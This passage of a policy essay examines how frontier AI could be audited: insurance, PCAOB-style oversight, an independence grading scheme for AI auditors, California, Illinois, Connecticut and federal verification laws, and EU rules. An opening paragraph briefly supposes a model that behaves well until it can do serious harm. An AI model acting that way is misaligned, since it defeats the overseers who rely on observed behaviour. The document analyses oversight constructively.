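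Weil also expects precautions against ordinary losses, such as better containment and closer monitoring, to make catastrophes less likely. This is plausible for a model that breaks out of a test environment by accident. It is less plausible for a model that behaves well until it has a chance to do serious harm, because such a model would cause no small losses from which the insurer could learn.

Trout (2024) proposes that the government cover AI disasters and charge developers according to the risk they create. Someone in government would then have to estimate that risk, which requires the expertise that Weil hopes to do without. Trout also acknowledges that a government could not pay after an existential catastrophe. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn high interest but lose their money if a disaster occurs. These bonds bring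 in more capital, but investors can't lose more than they put in.

Uncertainty about how likely a loss is causes problems even when an insurer could afford the loss. Suppose one insurer thinks a $1 billion loss has a one in 100 chance of happening each year, and another thinks the chance is one in 10,000. The first would charge about $10 million a year and the second about $100,000, so the developer would choose the second. Even if the first insurer is right, the second has a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim, and during that time it will seem to have judged the risk better. Weil notes that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before either had a record of losses. This shows that insurers will price a new risk, but not that they will price it accurately.

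Some insurers would rather not cover AI at all. Tech Policy Press' *Why insurers may unwittingly become AI safety champions* reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have sought permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, insurers cannot see which models their clients run or whether the clients' claimed safeguards exist. It adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify clients' security. Insurers may therefore need trustworthy audits before they can price AI risk sensibly.

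### How the PCAOB inspects auditors

Public companies in the United States still choose and pay their own auditors, but an outside body has inspected the auditors' work since the Enron scandal. Congress created that body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), in 2002. Fees from public companies and brokers fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission appoints its members and approves its budget. It inspects firms with more than 100 public clients every year and smaller ones every three years, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*.

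Inspectors pick a sample of finished audits, mostly ones they consider risky, and go through the auditors' files. They look for audits where the firm did not have enough evidence for its opinion. The board publishes the results for each firm, and it can fine auditors or bar them from the work.

The inspectors found this kind of deficiency in 12% of the audits they examined at the four largest firms in 2020. The rate rose to 26% in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 20% in 2024. In 2025 it was 8% (Flook, 2026, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*). At Ernst & Young, inspectors faulted 18 of 64 audits in 2024 and 3 of 64 in 2025 (Accounting Today, *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*).

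The PCAOB (2026) warns in its report on Deloitte that a deficiency in an audit does not necessarily mean the client's financial statements are wrong. An auditor who did too little work may still have reached the right answer.

The sharp improvement in 2025 may also be misleading. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calculates that the rate would have been 17% had it followed the trend since 2022, or 14% if the 2022 figure is excluded. It adds that the PCAOB published a staff study of the previous year's smaller improvement but has not commented on the 2025 one.

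At the time, the PCAOB's leadership was replaced and its budget cut under pressure from the Trump administration, according to Ellis's *PCAOB finally publishes first audit inspection reports of Canadian accounting firms* (2026). Its enforcement also slowed. In 2025 it finalised 28 cases against auditors before its chair left in July and only five afterwards, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026). The earlier cases accounted for $17.3 million of the year's $17.6 million in penalties.

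If 20% of audits were still deficient but inspectors noticed only 40% of those, they would report a rate of 8%. The published figure could therefore reflect better audits or weaker inspections. Inspectors still reported deficiencies in about a third of the audits they examined at BDO and Grant Thornton, the next two firms. The best way to settle the question would be for a separate team to reinspect some of the same files.

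### A PCAOB for AI

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a similar non-profit body to oversee AI auditors. It would set standards, accredit auditors and fine them or withdraw accreditation when they do poor work. A government would give final approval to the standards. The body could pay experts more than a government does, which matters when AI companies are competing to hire them. To check an audit, it could give a second auditor the same access and compare the results.

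To limit political influence, the paper suggests giving several governments the power to appoint and remove board members. This might protect the body from the kind of pressure the PCAOB has faced, but Washington seems unlikely to let foreign appointees help decide who may audit American AI companies. The paper also recommends varied sources of funding and many board members from outside both the AI and auditing industries.

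Frontier AI has too few audits for deficiency rates to be very informative. If an auditor completes five audits a year and each has a 20% chance of being deficient, inspectors who review all five have a 33% chance of finding nothing wrong. An AI oversight body would therefore have to rely more on repeat audits and on models with planted flaws.

Weil doubts that a government could oversee AI auditors well, and argues that one with enough expertise to second-guess them would have much less need for private auditors. This is partly right, because government inspectors would need much the same skills as the auditors. But the government would need far fewer people to repeat one audit in ten than to do them all.

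Until such a body exists, *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers fund public reports on the quality of audits. The reports would cover, among other things, how often different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence.

### Grading independence when the auditor is an AI

Rules on auditor independence usually deal with people and money. In September 2026 Ghanem and Al-Bander proposed a protocol that grades independence from 0 to 3 in each of three areas: people and money, whether the auditor uses the same AI as the system under audit, and whether anyone could have altered the records.

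| Grade | Who controls the auditor | AI shared with the audited system | How reliable the records are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The audited system or its operators | Same model, safeguards, tools and hosting | The system's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Different version of the model, with some shared parts | Logs that the system cannot edit but its provider can |
| 2 | An outside firm that the auditee pays | Different vendor, model family and tools | Signed records with an outside witness, so later changes show |
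| 3 | A third party appoints and pays the auditor | No shared AI, and checks that anyone can repeat | Records from secure hardware that proves which program ran |

An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. An audit therefore gets a 0 if the auditor uses the developer's model to read the developer's account, even if a regulator appointed the auditor.

An AI auditor can check every invoice or read millions of transcripts, where people could read only a sample. The trouble is that it may overlook the same things as the system it is checking. If two systems each miss a share p of faults, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is:

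p² + ρp(1 − p)

If each system misses 10% of faults and their misses are uncorrelated, they both miss the same 1% of faults, so the second system catches 90% of what the first missed. The results from the panel of nine AI judges described earlier imply a correlation of about 0.44. With that correlation, both systems miss the same 5% or so, and the second catches only about half of what the first missed. Those judges came from seven model families, so hiring an auditor that uses a different vendor's model helps less than the uncorrelated case suggests. The top grade therefore also requires an ordinary program with fixed rules for the most important checks, such as matching each invoice with a delivery.

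Ghanem and Al-Bander applied the protocol on paper to a purchasing agent with four kinds of fault. An internal team that used the same family of AI and the provider's logs would find and report 5.9% of two kinds and none of the others. An outside firm with the same family of AI and better records would reach 8.9% on the kinds it was worst at finding and reporting. An internal team with different AI and the best records would reach 51.6%, and an outside firm with both would reach 77.3%.

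These figures come from assumptions, such as the internal team reporting 60% of what it finds and the outside firm 90%, not from tests of real auditors. Under other plausible assumptions, the 5.9% could be anywhere from 2.0% to 15.7%. The overall grade can also mislead, because it is the lowest of the three separate grades. The internal team with different AI gets a 1 because of who controls it, but in this model it does better than an audit with a 2 in all three columns. The three separate grades are therefore more useful to a buyer than the overall grade.

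Reliable records can also be incomplete. The transcripts Anthropic overlooked when it searched for security incidents could have been authentic. Under the protocol, auditors therefore state what each important record covers and what it leaves out, and a named person, not an AI, must sign the opinion. That person will need to know how well the AI auditor works, which accounting firms do not always track. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a British regulator's review that found that none of the six largest UK audit firms formally monitored how automated tools affected audit quality.

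### Who funds the case for AI auditing

Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes audits of frontier AI. By January 2026 it had raised $7.5 million of its $13 million goal, according to *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026). One of its donors is AIUC, which certifies and insures AI agents and would gain if more companies needed audits. *Frontier AI Auditing*, two of whose authors work at AIUC, describes insurers as "natural principals for auditing services".

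AVERI has some safeguards. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage names its institutional donors and states that none provides most of its funding. AVERI does not plan to sell audits, though it has pilot projects. Its other donors include current and former employees of frontier AI companies, but no executives. Several developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have also offered it free use of their models. Brundage told Kahn that AIUC gave money because it sees auditing as a valuable way to check compliance with the standards it writes. The paper does not go as far as recommending that insurers pay for audits, and it lists its authors' employers, so readers can at least take the connection into account.

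AVERI also belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum, as do METR and Transluce. Bak-Coleman complains in an earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), that wealthy people invest in AI companies and fund charities that support the evaluators, while staff move between all three. For example, Rajiv Dattani, one of the two AIUC authors, sits on METR's board. Bak-Coleman asks whether the public would trust an environmental inspector with similar ties to BP and Shell.

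These connections could bias evaluators in either direction. A donor with shares in Anthropic might prefer a reassuring report, while a donor from effective altruism, a movement whose members often worry about AI catastrophe, might prefer an alarming one. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on evaluators for their ties to that movement. Disclosure does not show which influence is stronger. A blind test with both sound and faulty models could give some indication, because a lenient evaluator would miss too many real faults and an alarmist one would report too many false ones.

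## Laws that rely on private AI auditors

A government that wants AI companies audited can employ its own experts, or it can leave the work to private firms and decide which firms qualify. In 2026 Connecticut, Illinois and California passed laws that rely on private firms, and a bill in Congress would do the same nationally. The European Union has used private assessors for much longer, which provides some evidence of their results.

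### Licensed private oversight

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, calls the idea "regulatory markets". The government chooses an outcome, such as keeping the chance that a model helps someone build a biological weapon below a certain level. It then licenses private regulators to achieve that outcome. Every AI developer must hire one of them but can choose which. The private regulators write the detailed rules and compete for clients, and the government can withdraw a licence from one that does poor work.

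Dean Ball, a policy analyst, has argued for a version called "private governance", in which developers would join voluntarily and get some protection from lawsuits in return. Weil says that the non-profit Fathom turned this version into model legislation. Most of the resulting bills call the private bodies independent verification organizations, or IVOs.

The main argument for this approach is speed. A legislature that wrote a testing rule for chatbots in 2023 would have had to amend it once companies began selling agents that act on their own. A private verifier can add a test the same week someone discovers a new attack. It can also pay salaries that a government department can't match, and it may lose clients to a rival with better methods. Fathom praises the federal bill for leaving the choice of tests to competing verifiers while letting the government revoke the licence of any verifier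 whose work "does not hold up in the field".

The history of California's law supports the point about speed. Legislators introduced SB 813 in early 2025, and state officials have until January 2028 just to decide how a firm qualifies as a verifier. But speed does not make a verifier accurate, and one that can change its tests within a week can also weaken them that quickly if a client threatens to leave.

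### When the state licenses a bad verifier

The main objection is that the state must still be able to tell good verifiers from bad ones. Suppose it licenses five verifiers, four of which catch 90% of unsafe systems and one of which catches only 20%. As in the earlier examples, 200 of 1,000 systems are unsafe, and every verifier wrongly fails 5% of sound ones. If the developers of unsafe systems know which verifier is careless, they will all use it, and it will certify 160 of the 200 unsafe systems. If the developers of sound systems divide equally among the five, more than half of the careless verifier's certificates will go to unsafe systems.

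About 17% of the systems certified by the five verifiers would be unsafe, the same share as if the state had licensed only the careless one. Real developers know less about their own systems and the verifiers than the developers in this example, so the damage would probably be smaller, but one bad licence can still undo much of the benefit of the others.

Supporters of these laws can reply that judging a verifier is easier than judging a model. An agency doesn't need to invent the best test for dangerous abilities if it can send each verifier models with known faults and count how many faults the verifier finds. This is a good answer only if the agency runs such tests. Where harms are rare, it would take too long to judge verifiers by waiting for the systems they certified to fail in use.

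Private auditors can miss serious fraud, as one did with medical devices in Europe. For years the French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with industrial silicone, while TÜV Rheinland, a private certifier working under EU law, approved its quality system. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptured implants. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such certifiers had no general duty under the old rules to examine the devices themselves or to visit without warning. Newer EU rules require unannounced visits.

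### What became of SB 813

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813 and a companion law, AB 1405, on 9 September 2026 (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). But Weil's essay describes SB 813 as having failed, and some summaries still describe a version that legislators abandoned.

Under an early version of California's SB 813, the state's attorney general would have chosen private bodies, for three years at a time, to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. Later versions, traced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), dropped that presumption and created a state commission instead. By June 2026 the commission was to write two sets of standards, one for minimum compliance with the law and one for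 more advanced safety.

The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven-member commission could understand auditing methods in every field that uses AI, including health care, finance and transport. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes this objection and suggests addressing it with working groups or more staff. In August, legislators removed the commission and the state standards from the bill. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed those changes but still called a state framework for independent verification organizations premature.

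The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, makes the Government Operations Agency responsible for designating IVOs. The agency must publish its criteria, and procedures for suspending IVOs, by 1 January 2028. Each applicant submits its qualifications and the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" it proposes to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant has enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and stays free of its clients' control. Clients may pay an IVO at market rates, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result.

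The verifiers will propose the tests, and the agency will have to judge whether they are good enough. Because of the August changes, the state doesn't have to write standards for every industry, but it still needs people who can recognise a weak benchmark. The agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These groups could supply some of that knowledge, though the engineers' employers would prefer tests that their own products pass.

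Hiring an IVO is voluntary. It gives a developer no immunity, but if someone later sues over harm from an AI system, the court may treat an audit under a recognised standard as relevant evidence. This gives developers a modest reason to take part and both sides in a lawsuit a reason to argue about the audit's quality. Plaintiffs' experts who ask for a verifier's detection rate might do more to improve verifiers than the agency does.

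IVOs must report to the agency and the legislature every year on their methods and on relevant changes in their funding and governance. They do not have to report how many faults they found or missed. The agency can consider suspending an IVO for misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor records, lapses in cybersecurity or conduct that casts doubt on its competence. If detection rates were measured, a poor one could presumably count as such conduct.

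### California's register of auditors

AB 1405 covers more firms and has more force. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the same agency. The law defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A covered audit is mainly a procedure audit, although the auditor may also test the product.

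California's SB 1119, signed on 10 September, requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Legislators had removed audit requirements from several earlier AI bills. Industry groups opposing an earlier version of AB 1405 called the supply of AI auditors "virtually non-existent". Their objection had some merit, but firms have little reason to train auditors until companies are required to hire them.

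The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) has several useful rules on independence:

- An auditor may not assess controls that it designed or operated for the client.
- Nobody on the audit team may negotiate for a job with the client during the audit.
- Nobody who worked on the subject of the audit as the client's employee in the previous 12 months may join the team.

If the METR team's work had been a covered audit, the second rule would have excluded the member who was discussing a job with Anthropic. Legislators dropped an earlier provision that would have barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit, so an auditor can still accept a job with a client the week after signing its audit.

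The audit report must describe what the auditor could not examine and any important gaps in evidence or access. This is better than a bare certificate, but the report goes to the client, with no general duty to publish it or send it to the state. The law also gives auditors no right of access. If a company withholds its logs, the auditor must report the gap, but the company controls the report.

Registration requires little proof of skill. An auditor lists any certifications it holds, the standards it uses and "the basis for any claims" about its methods' accuracy. It therefore has to explain where an accuracy figure comes from only if it claims one, such as catching 90% of faults. The law requires each team to have the skills for the job, but nobody tests those skills before the audit begins.

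The agency must state on its website that registration is not a state endorsement. But auditors must display their registration number in their advertising, and buyers are much more likely to see the number than the disclaimer. They could easily take it as a sign of state approval.

Licensed accountants also have to register, but the law treats them as meeting its requirements on independence, competence and the content of reports if they follow their own profession's rules. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, the California Board of Accountancy investigates. This avoids two sets of rules for the same people and puts an experienced disciplinary body in charge. However, the board's expertise is in accounting, and it may have to handle complaints about technical matters such as a badly designed test of a chatbot.

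### Illinois and the company's own framework

Illinois has gone further by making audits compulsory for the largest frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The law covers frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the audits begin on 1 January 2028. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it.

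Each of these companies must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Once a year an outside auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law's framework requirements. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", according to the California committee's analysis. The lead auditor signs a report that describes the company's internal controls, the auditor's methods, and any important departures from the law or conflicts of interest.

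The law sets the topics a framework must cover, but the company decides most of what it promises under each topic. Suppose a company's framework promises a test for whether a new model could help with a biological attack. Suppose also that one in ten models has that ability, and that the test catches 30% of those with no false alarms. About 7% of the models that pass the test will still have the ability. Even if an auditor proves that the company ran the test on every model, that figure will stay the same. The auditor would learn far more by also asking how often the test catches models known to have the ability, but it is unclear whether the law requires anyone to ask this.

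Annual audits can still prevent harm, because a company under commercial pressure may skip its own tests, and they make this harder to hide. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for repeated ones. Bad publicity may well deter a company with billions in revenue more than the fine does.

Readers outside the developer will see only what it leaves in the report. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) explains that the developer may redact trade secrets and material that could affect security. The developer then sends the redacted report to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency, and publishes a redacted copy with a summary. It must describe and justify its redactions as far as secrecy allows. It must keep the full report while it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward, but the law gives no state body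 an explicit right to read the unredacted version. The attorney general might obtain that version in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to sue.

Anthropic's redactions to METR's report on its research showed how much redaction can matter. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a stronger rule for a national law, under which evaluators would read the unredacted risk report and publish their view of whether the company's redactions were appropriate. Illinois could add such a rule without revealing trade secrets.

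### Connecticut, Virginia and Congress

Connecticut's pilot is closer to the original idea of regulatory markets. Under a law passed in the spring of 2026, the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs over several years. According to Weil, their certificates will help companies defend themselves in court but won't fully protect them. The limit of five should make it practical to study each verifier closely. The department would learn most if it gave all of them the same systems to assess, some with planted faults. Otherwise, the pilot may produce annual reports but no evidence of which verifier is best.

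Virginia's SB 384 orders only a study of whether IVOs would work and does not license any. WilmerHale nonetheless groups Virginia with California and Connecticut as states that have an auditing framework.

In Congress, the FRONTIER Act began as a discussion draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The draft would have required large frontier developers to hire a licensed IVO twice a year and to give it prompt access to unredacted material, staff and records. A federal centre would have set the IVOs' qualifications, reviewed their results and disciplined those that broke the rules. It would also have published summaries of audit findings across the industry, which no state law described here provides for.

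The bill that followed in July 2026 kept the licensing, and an under secretary would license and oversee the IVOs (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). The IVOs would continually assess whether the frameworks of "very large" developers adequately reduce catastrophic risk, according to the bill-tracking service BillTrack50. This is harder to judge than whether a company followed its framework, because a company could keep every promise in a framework that was too weak. The secretary of commerce could also suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

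According to Fathom, the July text sets one public standard, the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk. It lets the IVOs choose the tests, so they and the officials who oversee them would presumably decide much of what counts as adequate. The July text would also override some state laws on AI audits. As of early December 2026, the bill had not become law.

### When the EU requires an outside assessor

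The EU's AI Act lets most companies that sell "high-risk" AI check their own systems, without an independent assessment. These systems include programs that rank job applicants, score borrowers, mark exams or help judges. The company prepares technical documents, confirms that the system meets the Act's requirements and signs a declaration. An employer that buys the CV-ranking program from the earlier example will therefore probably have only the vendor's assessment that it complies.

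Outside assessors, which the Act calls notified bodies, check AI systems mainly in two situations. The first is biometrics, such as software that identifies people by their faces. A company can assess its own biometric system only if it fully applies European technical standards that the Commission has recognised, or equivalent specifications from the Commission. If no such standards exist, or the company doesn't follow them, it needs a notified body. The second is AI inside products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. The product's usual assessor then checks the AI too.

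The rules for notified bodies are stricter than anything in the American laws. National authorities designate these bodies and monitor their work, and each body must have staff with experience of the relevant AI technology and data. Notified bodies examine the developer's quality system and technical documents and can have full access to the data used to train and test the system. If the developer's tests are unconvincing, the notified body must run suitable tests itself. It can examine the trained model, including its parameters, only when other reasonable ways of checking have failed.

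The Act also makes it harder to shop around for a lenient assessor. A developer applying to one notified body must declare that it has not made the same application to another, and notified bodies must tell one another when they refuse or withdraw an approval. The California and Illinois laws leave this problem unsolved. In California, for example, a buyer cannot tell from an audit report whether an earlier auditor reached a worse conclusion.

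The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the technical standards were late and EU legislators agreed to a delay. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and biometrics, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Nobody yet knows how well notified bodies will assess AI under the Act.

### Outside evaluators for general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers of the most powerful ones must evaluate them and reduce "systemic risks", including help with weapons and loss of human control. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

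Under that chapter, companies have both their own staff and qualified independent evaluators test a model, with two main exceptions. A company can skip the outside test if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, under conditions the code defines. It can also skip it if it has searched early and publicly for qualified evaluators and found none, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. The second exception is sensible while good evaluators are scarce, but a company that sets unattractive terms could fail to find any.

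The code also has companies give some outside evaluators free access to their most capable model versions after release, including versions with few safeguards. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, receives available reports from outside evaluators, so it sees more than the public does. But nobody licenses the evaluators, and the code mostly leaves the choice of tests to the company and the evaluator, as long as the methods are up to date.

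The delay to the high-risk rules did not affect these duties. They began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Illinois lacks this way of checking an evaluator's work.

### What audits of large platforms have produced

The best evidence on compulsory private audits of algorithms comes from another European law, the Digital Services Act. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. Auditors get access to the company's data and premises and reach a separate conclusion on each of its duties. The company must respond to any recommendations within a month and later publish the audit report and its response.

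The first audit reports appeared in late 2024. Large accounting firms did most of the audits. EY audited Facebook, Instagram and Google's services, and KPMG audited TikTok. The consultancy FTI audited X, and Holistic AI, which specialises in AI, audited Wikipedia.

Several large platforms got a negative overall opinion, which is encouraging because the platforms had chosen and paid the auditors. The format probably helped, since it is harder for an auditor to hide a failure when giving a verdict on every duty than when writing a single general opinion, and one failed duty makes the overall result negative. But the overall result is a poor guide to how serious the failures are. A platform with one gap in its advertisement archive gets the same overall verdict as one that neglects most of its duties.

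Auditors can check specific duties fairly easily. For example, the law lists what an advertising archive must contain, so an auditor can check a sample of advertisements against that list. The duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as harm to children or elections, is much harder to audit, partly because there is no agreed way to measure how much a recommendation algorithm harms teenagers. Under the detailed rules for these audits, the platform tells the auditor which benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. The auditor can test the algorithm separately, but without an outside reference it is much easier to confirm that the company wrote a risk assessment than to judge whether the assessment is right.

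In several of the first reports, auditors also declined to reach a conclusion on duties that the European Commission was already investigating. Auditors have good reason to avoid contradicting a regulator during an investigation. But these were the duties on which others could later have compared the auditors' conclusions with the Commission's to judge how reliable the auditors were.

The European Commission still conducts its own investigations alongside the audits. Its first fine under the Digital Services Act was €120 million against X in December 2025, for misleading "verified" badges, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers. The investigation began in December 2023, before any audit report existed. The Commission receives the unredacted reports and can use them in later cases. But a government that required audits and employed nobody able to investigate would probably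 receive many reports and take little action on them.

### The laws side by side

| Law | Who sets the criteria | Who supplies the tests | Access for the auditor | Who sees the full report | Who checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | IVO proposes its methods; state agency judges them | IVO | No guarantee | Not specified | State agency |
| California AB 1405 | State law and recognised industry standards | Auditor | No guarantee, but the report must list gaps | Client | State agency; accountancy board for accountants |
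| Illinois SB 315 | The law, and the developer's own framework | Auditor checks the developer's tests | Everything reasonably necessary | Developer; the state gets a redacted copy | No licensing body |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | The bill requires "adequate" control of catastrophic risk | IVO | Unredacted records and staff in the earlier draft | Federal overseers get results | Commerce Department |
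| EU AI Act, notified bodies | The Act and European standards | Developer first, then the notified body if needed | Data; the model as a last resort | Notified body; authorities can obtain it | National authority |
| EU code of practice | The code and the developer's own framework | Developer and outside evaluator | Suitable model versions and information | AI Office | No licensing body |
| EU Digital Services Act | The Act, with the platform's own benchmarks | Auditor | Data and premises | Commission and national regulator | No licensing body |

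All these laws require expertise in some form, but mostly in general terms. SB 813 refers to "sufficient technical expertise", and the Digital Services Act requires "proven" expertise in risk management and technical competence. None requires auditors to show how often they find faults that someone else has planted.

The laws also differ in whether they name a technical reference, such as a published standard or test that specifies what the auditor should measure. The EU AI Act comes closest, because it relies on European standards for high-risk systems. But it requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy rather than a fixed minimum, and the developer declares the figures, so two face recognition programs with very different error rates could both comply. SB 813, the code of practice and the Digital Services Act leave most of the choice to the verifier or the company. AB 1405 requires auditors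 to follow recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist. Illinois refers to auditing standards, which cover how to gather evidence but not how to test a model.

California could fill part of this gap without a new law. The Government Operations Agency could use its criteria for IVOs to require applicants to report their detection and false alarm rates on models that someone else has prepared. AB 1405 also lets the agency adopt further professional standards for registered auditors, including standards on competence, though accountants who follow their profession's rules would be exempt. The agency would need people who can prepare those models, or who can at least tell whether a contractor has made the faults too easy to find.

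## Technical staff in regulators, standards bodies and boards

The regulators, standards committees and company boards that set, apply or enforce rules for AI can buy a great deal of technical work, but they need some technical staff of their own to decide what to buy and to notice when it is poor. For example, if California decides to test its verifiers on models with planted faults, someone in the Government Operations Agency will have to order those models and judge whether they are any good.

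### Six tasks

Most of a governance body's technical work falls into six tasks.

| Task | What its own staff must be able to do | What it can buy |
|---|---|---|
| Writing criteria | Decide which failures matter, and spot a requirement that a bad product could meet | Drafts, surveys of existing tests, advice on measurement |
| Commissioning tests | Specify the question, the version and the cases, and compare bids | The tests, computing power, specialists such as biologists |
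| Reading reports critically | Find what the auditor left out, and work out what the numbers can support | A second opinion on an unusual method |
| Repeating some checks | Choose which audits to repeat, and explain any mismatch | Most of the repeat work, from a firm with no ties to the first auditor |
| Investigating incidents | Secure the records within hours, and direct the inquiry | Forensic work, and extra people for a large case |
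| Deciding | Weigh the evidence and give reasons that would survive an appeal | Advice, but not the decision |

Suppose an agency hires a contractor to test a CV-ranking program "for bias". The cheapest test would only swap the first names on the CVs. An agency employee who knows the subject would ask for the fuller set of checks described earlier, run on the version that employers use. The contractor can do this work but is unlikely to volunteer for it at the same price.

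Assessing auditors' reports is the hardest task for an agency to outsource, because the agency then has to assess a consultant's report instead. It is much easier to hire a second firm to repeat the auditors' checks, because the firm can follow written instructions and the agency can compare the two sets of results.

### The intelligent customer

Nuclear power companies hire contractors for design, construction and safety analysis, but they remain responsible if something goes wrong. Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, therefore expects each company to be an "intelligent customer". Under the regulator's guide for inspectors, *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024), the company must know when it needs outside work, specify it, set suitable standards, supervise the contractor, and evaluate the result before accepting it.

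The company's staff don't have to be able to do a contractor's work themselves. If a contractor prepares the safety case, which is the argument that a plant is safe to run, the staff must still understand the limits of the analysis, make sure that the contractor used the right method and data, and challenge the assumptions. They should also be able to lead the presentation of the safety case to the regulator, because a manager who has to call the contractor whenever an inspector asks a question probably doesn't understand it.

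ONR considers direct employment generally the most secure source of this expertise. It accepts contractors who work inside the company and staff on loan from a parent company, provided the company could keep control of safety if they left. It also wants companies to find any job that only one person can do and plan for that person's absence. According to the guide, decisions about contractors contributed directly to the Buncefield oil depot fire in 2005 and the Deepwater Horizon explosion in 2010.

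The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) advises nuclear regulators to keep enough technical staff to decide when they need outside experts and to evaluate the advice they get. It also advises them not to delegate responsibility for core functions, such as writing regulations, assessing safety and inspecting plants. A small budget does not remove the need for in-house expertise. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects small nuclear companies to be especially good at judging their suppliers' work, because they depend on it more.

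Showing that an organisation can judge advice is much harder than claiming it. One way would be to give its staff five contractors' reports that each contain a serious planted error. A staff member who typically catches 80% of such errors would find at least four of the five about 74% of the time, while one who catches 30% would do so only about 3% of the time.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 shows what can happen when an agency doesn't properly examine the technical reports it receives. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. Employers may use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool.

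The audit required by Local Law 144 compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. A group's "impact ratio" is its selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. The law sets no minimum ratio, not even the 0.8 that US regulators use as a warning sign. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply, though it might be breaking other laws. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that the rules also leave auditors to work out how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

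In *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers five months after enforcement began. They found audit reports from only 18 employers and notices to applicants from only 13.

The other employers, for whom no audit was found, may still have complied with the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it applies to them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers could use the same program, and one could avoid an audit by saying that its recruiters give the score no more weight than the interview. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

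The audits that employers published looked good, with 96% of the 386 impact ratios in the first 13 distinct reports above 0.8. But an employer with a bad result has a strong reason to hide it, because the audit could help an applicant sue for discrimination. The published audits may therefore make the tools in use look better than they are.

In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues looked for every audit published by early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, including reports for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no public collection of audits, and some employers had replaced the previous year's audit with a new one at the same web address. Many of the audits had serious weaknesses, such as test data used in place of data from real applicants, unclear pooling of data and missing information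 on applicants' sex or race.

Missing information can change the result substantially. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the women's selection rate is 0.9 times the men's. The tool also rejected 40 applicants who did not state their sex. If they were all women, the true ratio would be 0.64. A reader trained in statistics would immediately ask about those 40 people.

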